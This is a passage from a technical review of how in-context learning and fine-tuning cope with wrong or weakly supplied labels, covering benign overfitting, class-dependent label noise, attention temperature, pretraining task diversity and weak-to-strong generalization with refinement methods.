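This noise is mild compared with a wrong label. Its standard deviation of 1 is less than a quarter of the labels' own, which is about 4.5, whereas reversing a label's sign typically moves it by 8.9. The closest match to wrong labels is "salt and pepper" noise, which changes only a few labels. Cheng and colleagues estimate that a model trained on clean labels does as well with this noise as without it up to a level of 0.22, which by their definition means changing 2.4% of the labels. The limit for normally distributed noise was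 0.45. They added only normally distributed noise in training, so their results don't show whether training on occasional wrong labels would help a model ignore them.

### Memorising wrong labels without harm

A model can also tolerate flipped labels if its pretraining contained none. Frei and Vardi (2025), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, proved this for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in real transformers. Each of their tasks has a hidden vector μ, which points in a random direction in d dimensions. A positive input is μ plus random noise, and a negative input is −μ plus random noise. Labels are +1 and −1, and the model predicts the sign of

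(1/k) (Σ_i y_i x_i) · W x,

where W is a matrix learned in pretraining. Frei and Vardi show that, with enough pretraining tasks, the trace and overall size of W are close to those of a multiple of the identity matrix. The following calculation treats W as exactly that and gives the noise a variance of 1 in every direction.

Multiplying an input by its label turns every correct demonstration into μ plus noise and every flipped one into −μ plus noise. If a share r of the k labels is flipped, these products add up to k(1 − 2r)μ plus noise. For a new input, this sum contributes k(1 − 2r)s² in favour of the right label, where s is the length of μ. The random part is roughly √(kd) when s is small.

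Now use one of the flipped demonstrations as the test input. The sum already contains this input with its wrong label, which adds the input's squared length, about d + s², in favour of the wrong answer. The other demonstrations add about [k(1 − 2r) + 1]s² in favour of the right one. The model therefore repeats the wrong label when

d > k(1 − 2r)s².

There is plenty of room for both results at once, because d is much larger than √(kd) in high dimensions. Take 10,000 dimensions and 20 demonstrations, four of them flipped:

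| Length of μ | Evidence for the right label of a new input | Standard deviation of that evidence | New inputs classified correctly | Answer for a flipped demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 452 | 75% | wrong |
| 20 | 4,800 | 515 | nearly all | wrong |
| 40 | 19,200 | 680 | nearly all | right |

The middle row is an example of benign overfitting, in which a model fits the errors in its data with almost no harm to its answers on new inputs. The noise in one input is nearly perpendicular to the noise in any other, so a wrong label mainly affects its own input. Frei and Vardi illustrate this with a prompt that gives Glasgow as the capital of the UK. The model would repeat the mistake for the UK but still answer "Ottawa" for Canada. The memorising stops in longer prompts. In the middle row, 42 demonstrations with the same share of flipped labels are enough for the others to outweigh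 a wrong label.

Their theorem bounds the zero-one loss for M pretraining tasks by

r + 2e^(−ck) + 2e^(−cρ√d) + 4e^(−cρs) + 2e^(−cρ√k s²/√d),

with ρ = min(M/d, 1) / log²(2M²/δ).

Here c is a constant, and δ controls the chance of an unrepresentative set of pretraining tasks. The term r appears because the test labels have the same flip rate, and it disappears if predictions are scored against the correct labels. Increasing the number of tasks, M, improves the bound until M is about d, although on the order of √d tasks can be enough if μ is long and the prompt has many demonstrations. The pretraining tasks must be easy, with the length of μ at least on the order of √d.

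The ideal Bayesian predictor for this mixture would also memorise these labels. All possible vectors μ have the same length, so the likelihood of the demonstrations is proportional to exp(μ · Σ y_i x_i). Adding a test input x with label y changes the sum to Σ y_i x_i + yx. Averaged over every direction of μ, the likelihood grows with the length of this sum, so the more likely label is the one that makes the sum longer, which is the sign of (Σ y_i x_i) · x. Labels were never wrong in pretraining, so the ideal predictor treats every label in the prompt as correct.

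Frei and Vardi think noisy pretraining might produce a qualitatively different algorithm. Their proof studies the matrix that fits every pretraining label with the largest margin, and such a matrix may not exist if some labels are wrong.

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, tested the same one-matrix model with prompts of 20 demonstrations. They report 100% accuracy on both the context labels and new inputs with 500 dimensions and 20% of the context labels flipped. They also report benign overfitting with 40% flipped, and say that only accuracy on training tasks stayed below 100%.

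These results are hard to reconcile with the set-up. If each of 20 labels has a 40% chance of being flipped, more than half are wrong in 13% of prompts and exactly half in another 12%. A prompt with mostly wrong labels looks just like a prompt for −μ with mostly right ones, so no method can classify more than about 81% of new inputs correctly. With 20% flipped, the condition above puts the 500-dimensional model at the threshold for memorisation, where it should repeat only a little over half of the wrong labels. Perhaps only the training prompts contained flipped labels. The experiment would then show that the model can learn despite noisy training prompts, but not that it overfits benignly.

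A second set of experiments, which also flipped the labels of the test inputs, is more convincing. With 20% of the labels flipped, 1,500 dimensions and a μ of length 9, the model matched 99% of the context labels and 80% of the test labels, which is the most one can expect when a fifth of them are wrong. With a μ of length 1.35, accuracy on the test labels fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

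With 30% of labels flipped, the model matched 68% of the test labels in 500 dimensions but only 63% in 1,000 or 1,500, even though μ was longer. A multiple of the identity matrix would match about 68% in all three cases. The drop in accuracy therefore probably comes from training, because the learned matrix grows from 250,000 entries to 2.25 million while the training labels remain noisy.

### When one class has more wrong labels

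So far, both classes have had the same flip rate. An annotator might instead miss sarcasm and mislabel only the unfavourable reviews. He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, analysed such cases with a mixture that has a usual meaning for each label. Positive inputs cluster around a centre near θ and negative ones around a centre near −θ. The centres vary between tasks with variance σ_M², and the inputs vary around their centre with variance σ². After n demonstrations labelled positive, the ideal estimate of the positive centre is

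(σ²θ + σ_M² Σ x_i) / (σ² + nσ_M²).

Pretraining has the same effect as a fixed number of extra demonstrations, as it does with Lin and Lee's clusters. Here the number is σ²/σ_M² per class. In a long prompt, the estimated centres are just the averages of the inputs under each label. The decision boundary lies halfway between them if both labels are equally common, and otherwise moves towards the centre of the rarer label.

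A set of 100 film reviews has 50 favourable ones around +1 and 50 unfavourable ones around −1. If 15 of the favourable reviews are labelled negative, the average input labelled negative rises from −1 to (−50 + 15)/65 = −0.54, which moves the midpoint from 0 to 0.23. The labels are now 65 negative and 35 positive, which pushes the boundary further, to 0.33 if σ is 0.5. The predictor then gets 91% of favourable reviews and 99.6% of unfavourable ones right, compared with 97.7% of each without the flips. Splitting the 15 flips evenly between the classes would leave the boundary at zero and accuracy at 97.7%, so the overall flip rate alone does not determine the damage.

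He and colleagues state that, for long prompts, lowering a class's flip rate raises accuracy on that class as long as the two classes' flip rates sum to less than one. When the rates sum to one, the two estimated centres coincide, and when the sum exceeds one, they swap sides. Simulations with a GPT-2-style model agreed with this pattern. Tests of Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B on SST-2 with 50 demonstrations also agreed, at least on how each class's accuracy depends on its own flip rate.

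According to the paper's explanation, the boundary moves towards the negative centre as positive labels become noisier, which is the wrong direction for these experiments. In the paper's formal model, some inputs labelled positive are actually negative, whereas the experiments relabel truly positive inputs.

The pretraining mixture can also make the count of each label matter more than the labels' meaning. He and colleagues pretrained another model on prompts in which exactly half of all labels, including the answer, were positive. When they labelled every demonstration positive, the model answered "negative" for most inputs, even clearly positive ones, because it had learned that the labels must balance. Natural text seldom has such a strict rule, but the result shows that a demonstration's label can influence the answer whether or not that label is correct.

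### Changing the attention temperature

Retraining is not the only way to make a model less sensitive to noise. In a transformer, attention compares the current token with each earlier token, giving a score, and the scores determine how much weight each earlier token gets:

weight_i ∝ exp(score_i / τ).

The attention temperature τ is a fixed setting, but a developer can change it after training. The lower it is, the more the weight concentrates on the best matches instead of spreading evenly. It is different from the better-known sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word.

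*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* derives the best value for linear regression with an approximate version of this attention. The squared error has the form P/τ² − 2Q/τ + S, so it is lowest at τ = P/Q. If only the label noise differs between pretraining and the prompt, and inputs and coefficients have a variance of 1, this comes to roughly

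τ_opt ≈ 1 + (d + σ_test²)/k.

With 50 dimensions and 50 demonstrations, the best temperature is 2.0 without noise and 2.5 with noise that has a standard deviation of 5. With 500 demonstrations, the best temperatures are 1.10 without noise and 1.15 with it, because a longer prompt averages out more of the noise.

In this simplified model, raising the temperature shrinks the prediction towards zero if the pretraining coefficients average zero. This reduces the squared error from noisy labels but cannot change the prediction's sign, so it would not correct any wrong answers in a task with labels +1 and −1.

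In real models, which have many layers, the temperature can change answers. The paper tested Llama2-7B on science questions, with some of the answers in the demonstrations replaced by related but wrong ones. One test varied the number of demonstrations while keeping 60% of the answers wrong, and the other varied the share of wrong answers with six demonstrations. In both tests, setting the temperature based on the ratio of the attention scores' variance to their mean increased the share of exactly correct answers. The best temperature also rose with the share of wrong answers, as the formula predicts.

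### The number of tasks in pretraining

Label noise affects how much weight a model gives each demonstration, and the number and spread of pretraining tasks affect which other tasks it could infer from them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks, M, in a mixture of linear regression problems. Below a threshold in M, the transformer behaved like Wurgaft and colleagues' memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. Above the threshold, it behaved more like ridge regression, the generalising predictor for these problems, and could solve new tasks. It no longer behaved like a Bayesian predictor with the training tasks as its prior.

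*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* puts the number at thousands of tasks for prompts of 16 or 64 examples, but notes that it varied widely in later studies. It also has a theorem on how fast the requirement grows. Apart from logarithms and constants, the gap between a model's error on new tasks and on its training tasks is at most

(L√k / √M) (1 + A√k + Bk).

L measures how much the model's predictions change when one example changes, A measures how strongly the task affects the data, and B measures how strongly earlier examples affect later ones. If L, A and B stay fixed, doubling the length of a long prompt calls for about four times as many tasks when the examples are independent, and about eight times as many when they are not.

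The paper tested the effect of dependence on the past by training models to predict the next step of a random process with a long memory. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this dependence was strong but made almost no difference when it was weak.

The spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. The paper's bound for the ideal predictor, described earlier, includes a term of ln(1/π(θ*)) nats for a task θ*. Under a standard normal distribution, this term grows as θ*²/2. Under a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, it grows only as (ν + 1) ln|θ*|. For a task at θ* = 10, the leading terms are 50 nats for the standard normal and 9.2 for a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The paper describes a trade-off between this advantage of heavier tails and the need for more pretraining tasks.

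### Whether the pretraining tasks resemble the test tasks

Adding tasks does not always help. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, worked out the error of a linear-attention model when the coefficients in pretraining and testing have different covariances. The part that depends on the match between them is

(1/d) tr(C_test K).

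C_test is the covariance of the test coefficients, and K is a matrix that gives more weight to directions that were weak in pretraining. With ample pretraining data,

K ≈ q(R + hI)⁻¹ + h²(R + hI)⁻².

R is the average of wwᵀ over the pretraining tasks, and q depends on the error left after pretraining. h is d/k times the sum of the noise variance and the average variance of the pretraining coefficients. A longer prompt lowers h, which lets the model use weaker directions.

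A simpler measure, (1/d) tr(C_test C_train⁻¹), illustrates the idea. Suppose two coefficients have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in pretraining. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. If their variances are 0.2 and 1.8 instead, it is 4.6, because most of the test signal lies in the direction that varied least in pretraining.

Letey and colleagues tested their full measure on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention. The full measure's rank correlation with the test error was 0.99, against 0.96 for the simple version and 0.39 for a standard measure of similarity between matrices. In the linear model, adding more tasks from the pretraining distribution could increase the error on badly matched test tasks. When tasks were scarce, the model did better if the pretraining tasks were concentrated in fewer directions than the test tasks, so pretraining on the test distribution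 was not always best.

### Guarantees against worst-case shifts

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, ask how badly a model could do if an adversary chose the test tasks. The adversary can pick any distribution of regression tasks within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the expected one. For linear attention with heads of dimension m, the worst-case error is at most

ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + ρ²/(2√k) + a term of order 1/k.

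They derive two scaling laws from this. The shift that a model can safely withstand grows as √m, and the number of extra demonstrations needed to make up for a shift grows as ρ². In simulations with m from 4 to 1,024, the safe shift grew as m^0.453, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. Tests on 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters agreed only qualitatively, and only for models that could learn in context.

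The bound supports the laws only within limits. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the ρ² term caps the safe shift however large m is. Adding demonstrations doesn't reduce the term containing √(d/m), and the number of demonstrations must grow as ρ⁴ to keep ρ²/(2√k) constant.

The adversary in this theorem changes the task but labels the demonstrations correctly for the new task, apart from ordinary noise, and the model is scored on the new task. If somebody reverses every label by mistake, a model robust in this sense should follow the reversed labels. Shi and colleagues score answers against the original task, so the theorem doesn't conflict with their explanation of why larger models are more sensitive to label noise.

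### What variety implies for wrong demonstrations

A generalising model eventually fits wrong labels too, so one would expect task variety in pretraining to reduce its tolerance for them. Most of these experiments can't test this for reversed labels, because they draw the coefficients from a distribution centred on zero, where w and −w are equally common and the labels have no usual meaning. Frei and Vardi's mixture has the same symmetry, so if more than half the labels were flipped, their model would fit the reversed task. The alignment measure can't detect the reversal either, since wwᵀ is the same for w and −w.

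For errors short of a reversal, the formulas suggest that tolerance should fall as the number of tasks, M, grows. The following is an inference from them, not a result in any of the papers. Suppose the user wants w₁, but the labels follow another vector, w*. By the closest-task rule, a predictor with a finite list of tasks will still settle on w₁ if no other task on the list is closer to w*. As the list grows, the typical distance between neighbouring tasks shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/d), and so does the size of the error that the predictor can tolerate. In eight dimensions, 256 times as many tasks would halve the tolerable error. Past the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, a long enough prompt should remove this tolerance.

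Random flips are less of a problem. If all the coefficient vectors have the same length and fewer than half of the labels have flipped signs, w₁ is still the best fit on the list on average, however many tasks there are. In a long prompt, a model that behaves like ridge regression would usually predict the right sign too, as in the earlier example with one cluster.

He and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because their mixture gives each label a usual meaning. They pretrained a model with θ equal to 0.5 in each of five dimensions and with σ² and σ_M² both equal to 1, so that pretraining carried only as much weight as one demonstration per class. They swapped the two classes in both the demonstrations and the test inputs. With 20 demonstrations, the model gave the swapped label about 87% of the time, so if the swap had been a mistake, the model would have given the intended label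 only about 13% of the time.

A model pretrained on a less varied mixture should have resisted the swapped demonstrations, for the same reason as with Lin and Lee's tight clusters. With σ_M² at 0.01, pretraining would carry as much weight as 100 demonstrations per class, more than enough to outweigh ten swapped ones. He and colleagues instead varied σ², which changes the same ratio but also makes the classes harder to tell apart, so changing only σ_M² would be a cleaner test.

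Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a varied mixture need not make a model gullible if its labels are noisy too.

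## Demonstrations labelled by a weaker model

In most of the experiments so far, somebody flipped the labels on purpose. In practice, labels are often wrong because whoever supplied them found the task too hard. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an extreme version of this problem at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise future models more capable than themselves, and they used small language models as stand-ins for the people. When they fine-tuned a strong model on a weak model's labels, the strong model usually became more accurate than its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They measured it by

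performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. The largest students often recovered more than half on language tasks, but students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer.

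Burns and colleagues also put weak labels into prompts with five demonstrations. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels and rose with the teacher's ability. For the largest models, these prompts worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, or better.

### Errors that follow a rule

A weaker model's labelling errors depend on the input. For example, a model that judges film reviews by keywords will mislabel "not wonderful" every time. Such errors can reduce accuracy far more than the same number of randomly flipped labels.

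Suppose the pretraining mixture contains ordinary sentiment classification (task A) and a task W, which labels a review positive whenever it contains a word of praise. Each task follows its own convention 90% of the time, and A is 99 times as common as W. The two conventions disagree on one review in five, so a teacher that always follows W's convention labels 80% of reviews correctly. Most of its labels fit both tasks equally well, but each label on a disputed review multiplies the odds of W over A by 9. W becomes more likely than A at the third disputed review, which is the fifteenth demonstration on average, and from then on the strong model repeats the teacher's mistakes.

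If a random 20% of the labels were wrong instead, A would gain an average of 0.26 nats on W per demonstration, and a longer prompt would increase its lead. The two prompts have the same share of wrong labels, but the teacher's errors all favour the same rival.

Burns and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features. The teachers used only some of the features, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than they were. When the labels were equally accurate but had random errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they added the teacher's opinion to every question, so the student could easily copy it. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

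Whether a strong model copies its teacher in context should therefore depend on whether something like W is in its pretraining mixture. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes, which suggests that small models' errors are hard to imitate. They expect human errors to be easier to imitate, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

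### Using weak labels to choose a concept

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, use the prompt to repair weak labels before training on them. Like Xie and colleagues, they assume that the strong model is a mixture of hidden concepts, such as an ordinary assistant and a pirate. Under this assumption, a weak teacher's answers in the prompt change only the weights of the concepts, and the content of the next answer still comes from the strong model's own version of each concept. The strong model can therefore pick up the pirate style without copying the teacher's factual errors. For example, Falcon-7B, answering as a pirate, said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. With weakly labelled demonstrations in its prompt, GPT-3.5 also answered as a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman.

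This can work only if the strong model already contains the desired behaviour. Somerstep and colleagues state this as a convex hull assumption, under which the target must be a weighted average of concepts the model already has. With two concepts, the target has to lie on the line segment between them, and with three, in the triangle they form.

The assumption helps because many errors move the teacher's answers out of the region of possible targets. Suppose a model with three concepts answers 100 questions, each with a single number. A set of answers is then a point in 100 dimensions, but the triangle of possible targets extends in only two of them. If the teacher's errors are random, moving its answers to the nearest point of the triangle removes at least about 98% of the squared error. It doesn't remove an error that points from the intended concept towards another one, because that error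 lies within the triangle. The reduction therefore depends on the errors being mostly random, though Somerstep and colleagues treat it as general.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for linear students trained on weak labels. A student that projects the labels onto the space of functions it can represent inherits only the part of the teacher's error that lies in that space. In one example, teachers with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on the direction of the teachers' largest errors.

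### The refinement procedure

Somerstep and colleagues cannot compute the nearest point of the hull, because nobody can observe a language model's concepts directly. They use in-context learning instead:

1. Set aside a few weakly labelled examples as demonstrations.
2. For each remaining question, discard the weak answer, put the demonstrations before the question, and let the strong model write a new answer.
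3. Fine-tune the strong model on the new answers, without the demonstrations.

They analyse this procedure for linear regression. Each concept has a coefficient vector β_θ of length one, at right angles to all the others, and the labels have noise of variance σ². The intended concept has coefficients β\* and prior weight π\*, while the teacher uses the wrong coefficients β^w. With d input dimensions and n refined labels, the expected excess error is at most a constant times

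dσ²/n + ((1 − π\*)/π\*) e^(−ρk), with ρ = (β\* · β^w)² / 36σ².

The second term is the error from giving weight to wrong concepts. It shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, even though all of them come from a flawed teacher. Halving the teacher's overlap with the intended concept, β\* · β^w, quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to make this term equally small.

The bound is loose. With σ = 0.5, an overlap of 0.8 and prior odds of 99 to 1 against the intended concept, the second term falls below 0.05 only after 107 demonstrations. A direct calculation shows that each demonstration favours the intended concept over any one rival by 1.07 nats on average, so about five demonstrations cancel those odds.

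The same calculation shows how much the theorem depends on one of its assumptions. For inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the paper, the average evidence per demonstration for the intended concept over a rival θ is

(β\* · β^w − β_θ · β^w) / 3σ².

The theorem assumes that the teacher's coefficients have no overlap with any rival, which makes the second product zero, so any positive overlap with the intended concept is enough. But if the teacher's overlap is 0.5 with the intended concept and 0.7 with a rival, each demonstration favours the rival on average, as the closest-task rule implies, and a longer prompt strengthens that preference.

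Somerstep and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix that extends their result to hidden Markov models. They add a condition to exclude cases where, for example, the teacher's text is exactly what the strong model would produce under another concept.

### Pirates, arithmetic and false biographies

In the experiments, the student models GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini learned to talk like pirates from answers written by weaker teachers (Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a small Gemma model), with five demonstrations per prompt. GPT-4o graded the students' answers from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style. Plain fine-tuning on the teachers' answers taught the style but lowered the content scores well below those of the unmodified model, especially when the teacher was poor.

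Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two methods based on those of Burns and colleagues. One trains an intermediate model first, and the other trains on both the teacher's answers and the strong model's own. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on 100 questions from each of two tests, averaged over the four teachers:

| Method | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
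|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Intermediate model | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Both sets of answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Only refinement did fairly well on both content and style, but it transferred less of the style on AlpacaEval than training through an intermediate model did.

The mathematics experiments used weak solutions from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024), which had independently developed a similar method with four randomly chosen weak demonstrations. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on the weak solutions did not improve it on either of two datasets and often made it worse. Fine-tuning it on refined solutions, written with only two or three demonstrations in the prompt, did improve it. GPT-4o-mini gained little. The experiments included no comparison with solutions that the strong model wrote without weak demonstrations,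 so it is unclear how much the weak labels contributed.

When errors in the demonstrations have a common theme, a strong model can infer the wrong values from them. In one experiment, researchers wanted to teach a model to write more often about women in male-dominated professions, using biographies of famous women with factual errors inserted. When they asked the strong model to infer the values behind these biographies, it inferred what they call toxic values, because the biographies misrepresented the women's achievements. They then asked it to improve each biography separately instead. After training on the improved versions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9.03 out of 10 for accuracy, against 7.80 after training on the false ones, and 96% of its stories were about women. Some errors remained in the improved biographies, including a claim that the engineer Judith Love Cohen helped to save the crew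 of a fictional ship.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms both its teacher and itself before training. Fine-tuning on weak labels can meet this standard. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice answers from a model that was right only 52.6% of the time. The student's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.0%, close to the 87.0% it reached with correct answers. It rose to 87.1% when they kept only the answers that a small network rated most likely to be right, based on the teacher's internal activity. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions may be too scattered to teach a consistent wrong rule. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) adds theoretical support by describing settings where weak labels look almost like random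 guesses and a student trained on enough of them still learns the task.

### Why refined labels remain biased

Some of the same researchers reached a less favourable result for refinement in a follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025). They prove for a more general mixture that both fine-tuning on weak labels and refining those labels give biased estimates of the target, even with unlimited weakly labelled questions.

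Fine-tuning produces a compromise between the teacher's behaviour and the strong model's original behaviour. Both differ from the target, and their errors generally don't cancel, while in the 2024 regression model they can't. If the teacher and the strong model each start with a squared error of 1, an even compromise has a squared error of at least 0.5.

With refinement, the bias comes from uncertainty about the concept. Let q(θ′ | x) be the share of answers to x that should come from concept θ′, and π̂(θ | x) the share of refined answers that do come from concept θ. The refined answers have the distribution

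Σ_θ p_θ(y | x) π̂(θ | x), with π̂(θ | x) = Σ_θ′ q(θ′ | x) P(θ | x, θ′),

where P(θ | x, θ′) is the average weight that the strong model gives to concept θ when the weak labels came from θ′. Suppose every answer should be in pirate style, but the demonstrations raise the pirate's weight only to 90%. One refined answer in ten will then come from another concept, and refining another 10,000 questions won't change that proportion. A teacher's characteristic errors make the confusion worse, because the strong model does not know about them and judges the weak labels by its own idea of each concept.

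In the 2024 theorem, the effect of wrong concepts vanishes as the number of demonstrations in each prompt increases. The bias in the 2025 paper remains when only the number of refined labels increases, so the two results are compatible. Longer prompts would remove the bias if the target is a single concept and the weak labels fit it best, but not if the target is a blend of concepts. For example, if 70% of the demonstrations are in pirate style and 30% are not, a model that infers one concept per prompt will eventually converge on one style and lose the blend.

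### A consistent alternative

The 2025 paper also describes a procedure that does converge to the target. It separates the strong model's answers into concepts and estimates each one. It then does the same for the teacher's answers and matches each resulting concept to the most similar one in the source data. The final model combines the strong model's versions of the concepts in the teacher's proportions. The teacher's errors don't carry over because the procedure uses the teacher's answers only to find those proportions.

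The consistent procedure depends on two conditions. First, the data must determine the concepts uniquely. For the hidden Markov mixture, the proof requires every hidden state to have a token that no other state can produce, which is unlikely in natural language. Second, the teacher's version of each concept must be closer to its proper match than to any other concept. This condition is violated if the teacher's errors make its answers look like a different concept, so the procedure can fail on the same kind of error as refinement does.

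It may also need a lot of data. In the regression example, the guaranteed error falls as n^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 256 times as many examples. Other mixtures allow faster rates.

Somerstep and colleagues tried a simplified version on the pirate task. They clustered the source model's answers, picked the cluster most similar to the weak answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The model learned the style without losing accuracy, whereas refinement transferred the style only partly. Pirate talk is easy to tell from ordinary prose, but it's much harder to see how clustering would separate sound mathematical reasoning from plausible mistakes, and the researchers say the procedure may not be practical for such tasks.

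More weak labels can't determine which concept is right if the teachers share an error. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds with identical inputs and identical labels from two teachers. A student trained on the first teacher's labels has a squared error 3 lower than that teacher's in one world and 1 higher in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds. Disagreements between teachers show only how their errors differ, so a filter that keeps only answers on which a weak and a strong model agree, as used in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, would not catch a mistake both models make.

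A few correct labels can shift the odds from W to A if they are on inputs where the two disagree. In the keyword example, after three disputed reviews with the teacher's labels, the odds favour W by about 7 to 1. One more disputed review with a correct label puts A narrowly ahead again, while a correct label on an undisputed review does not change the odds.
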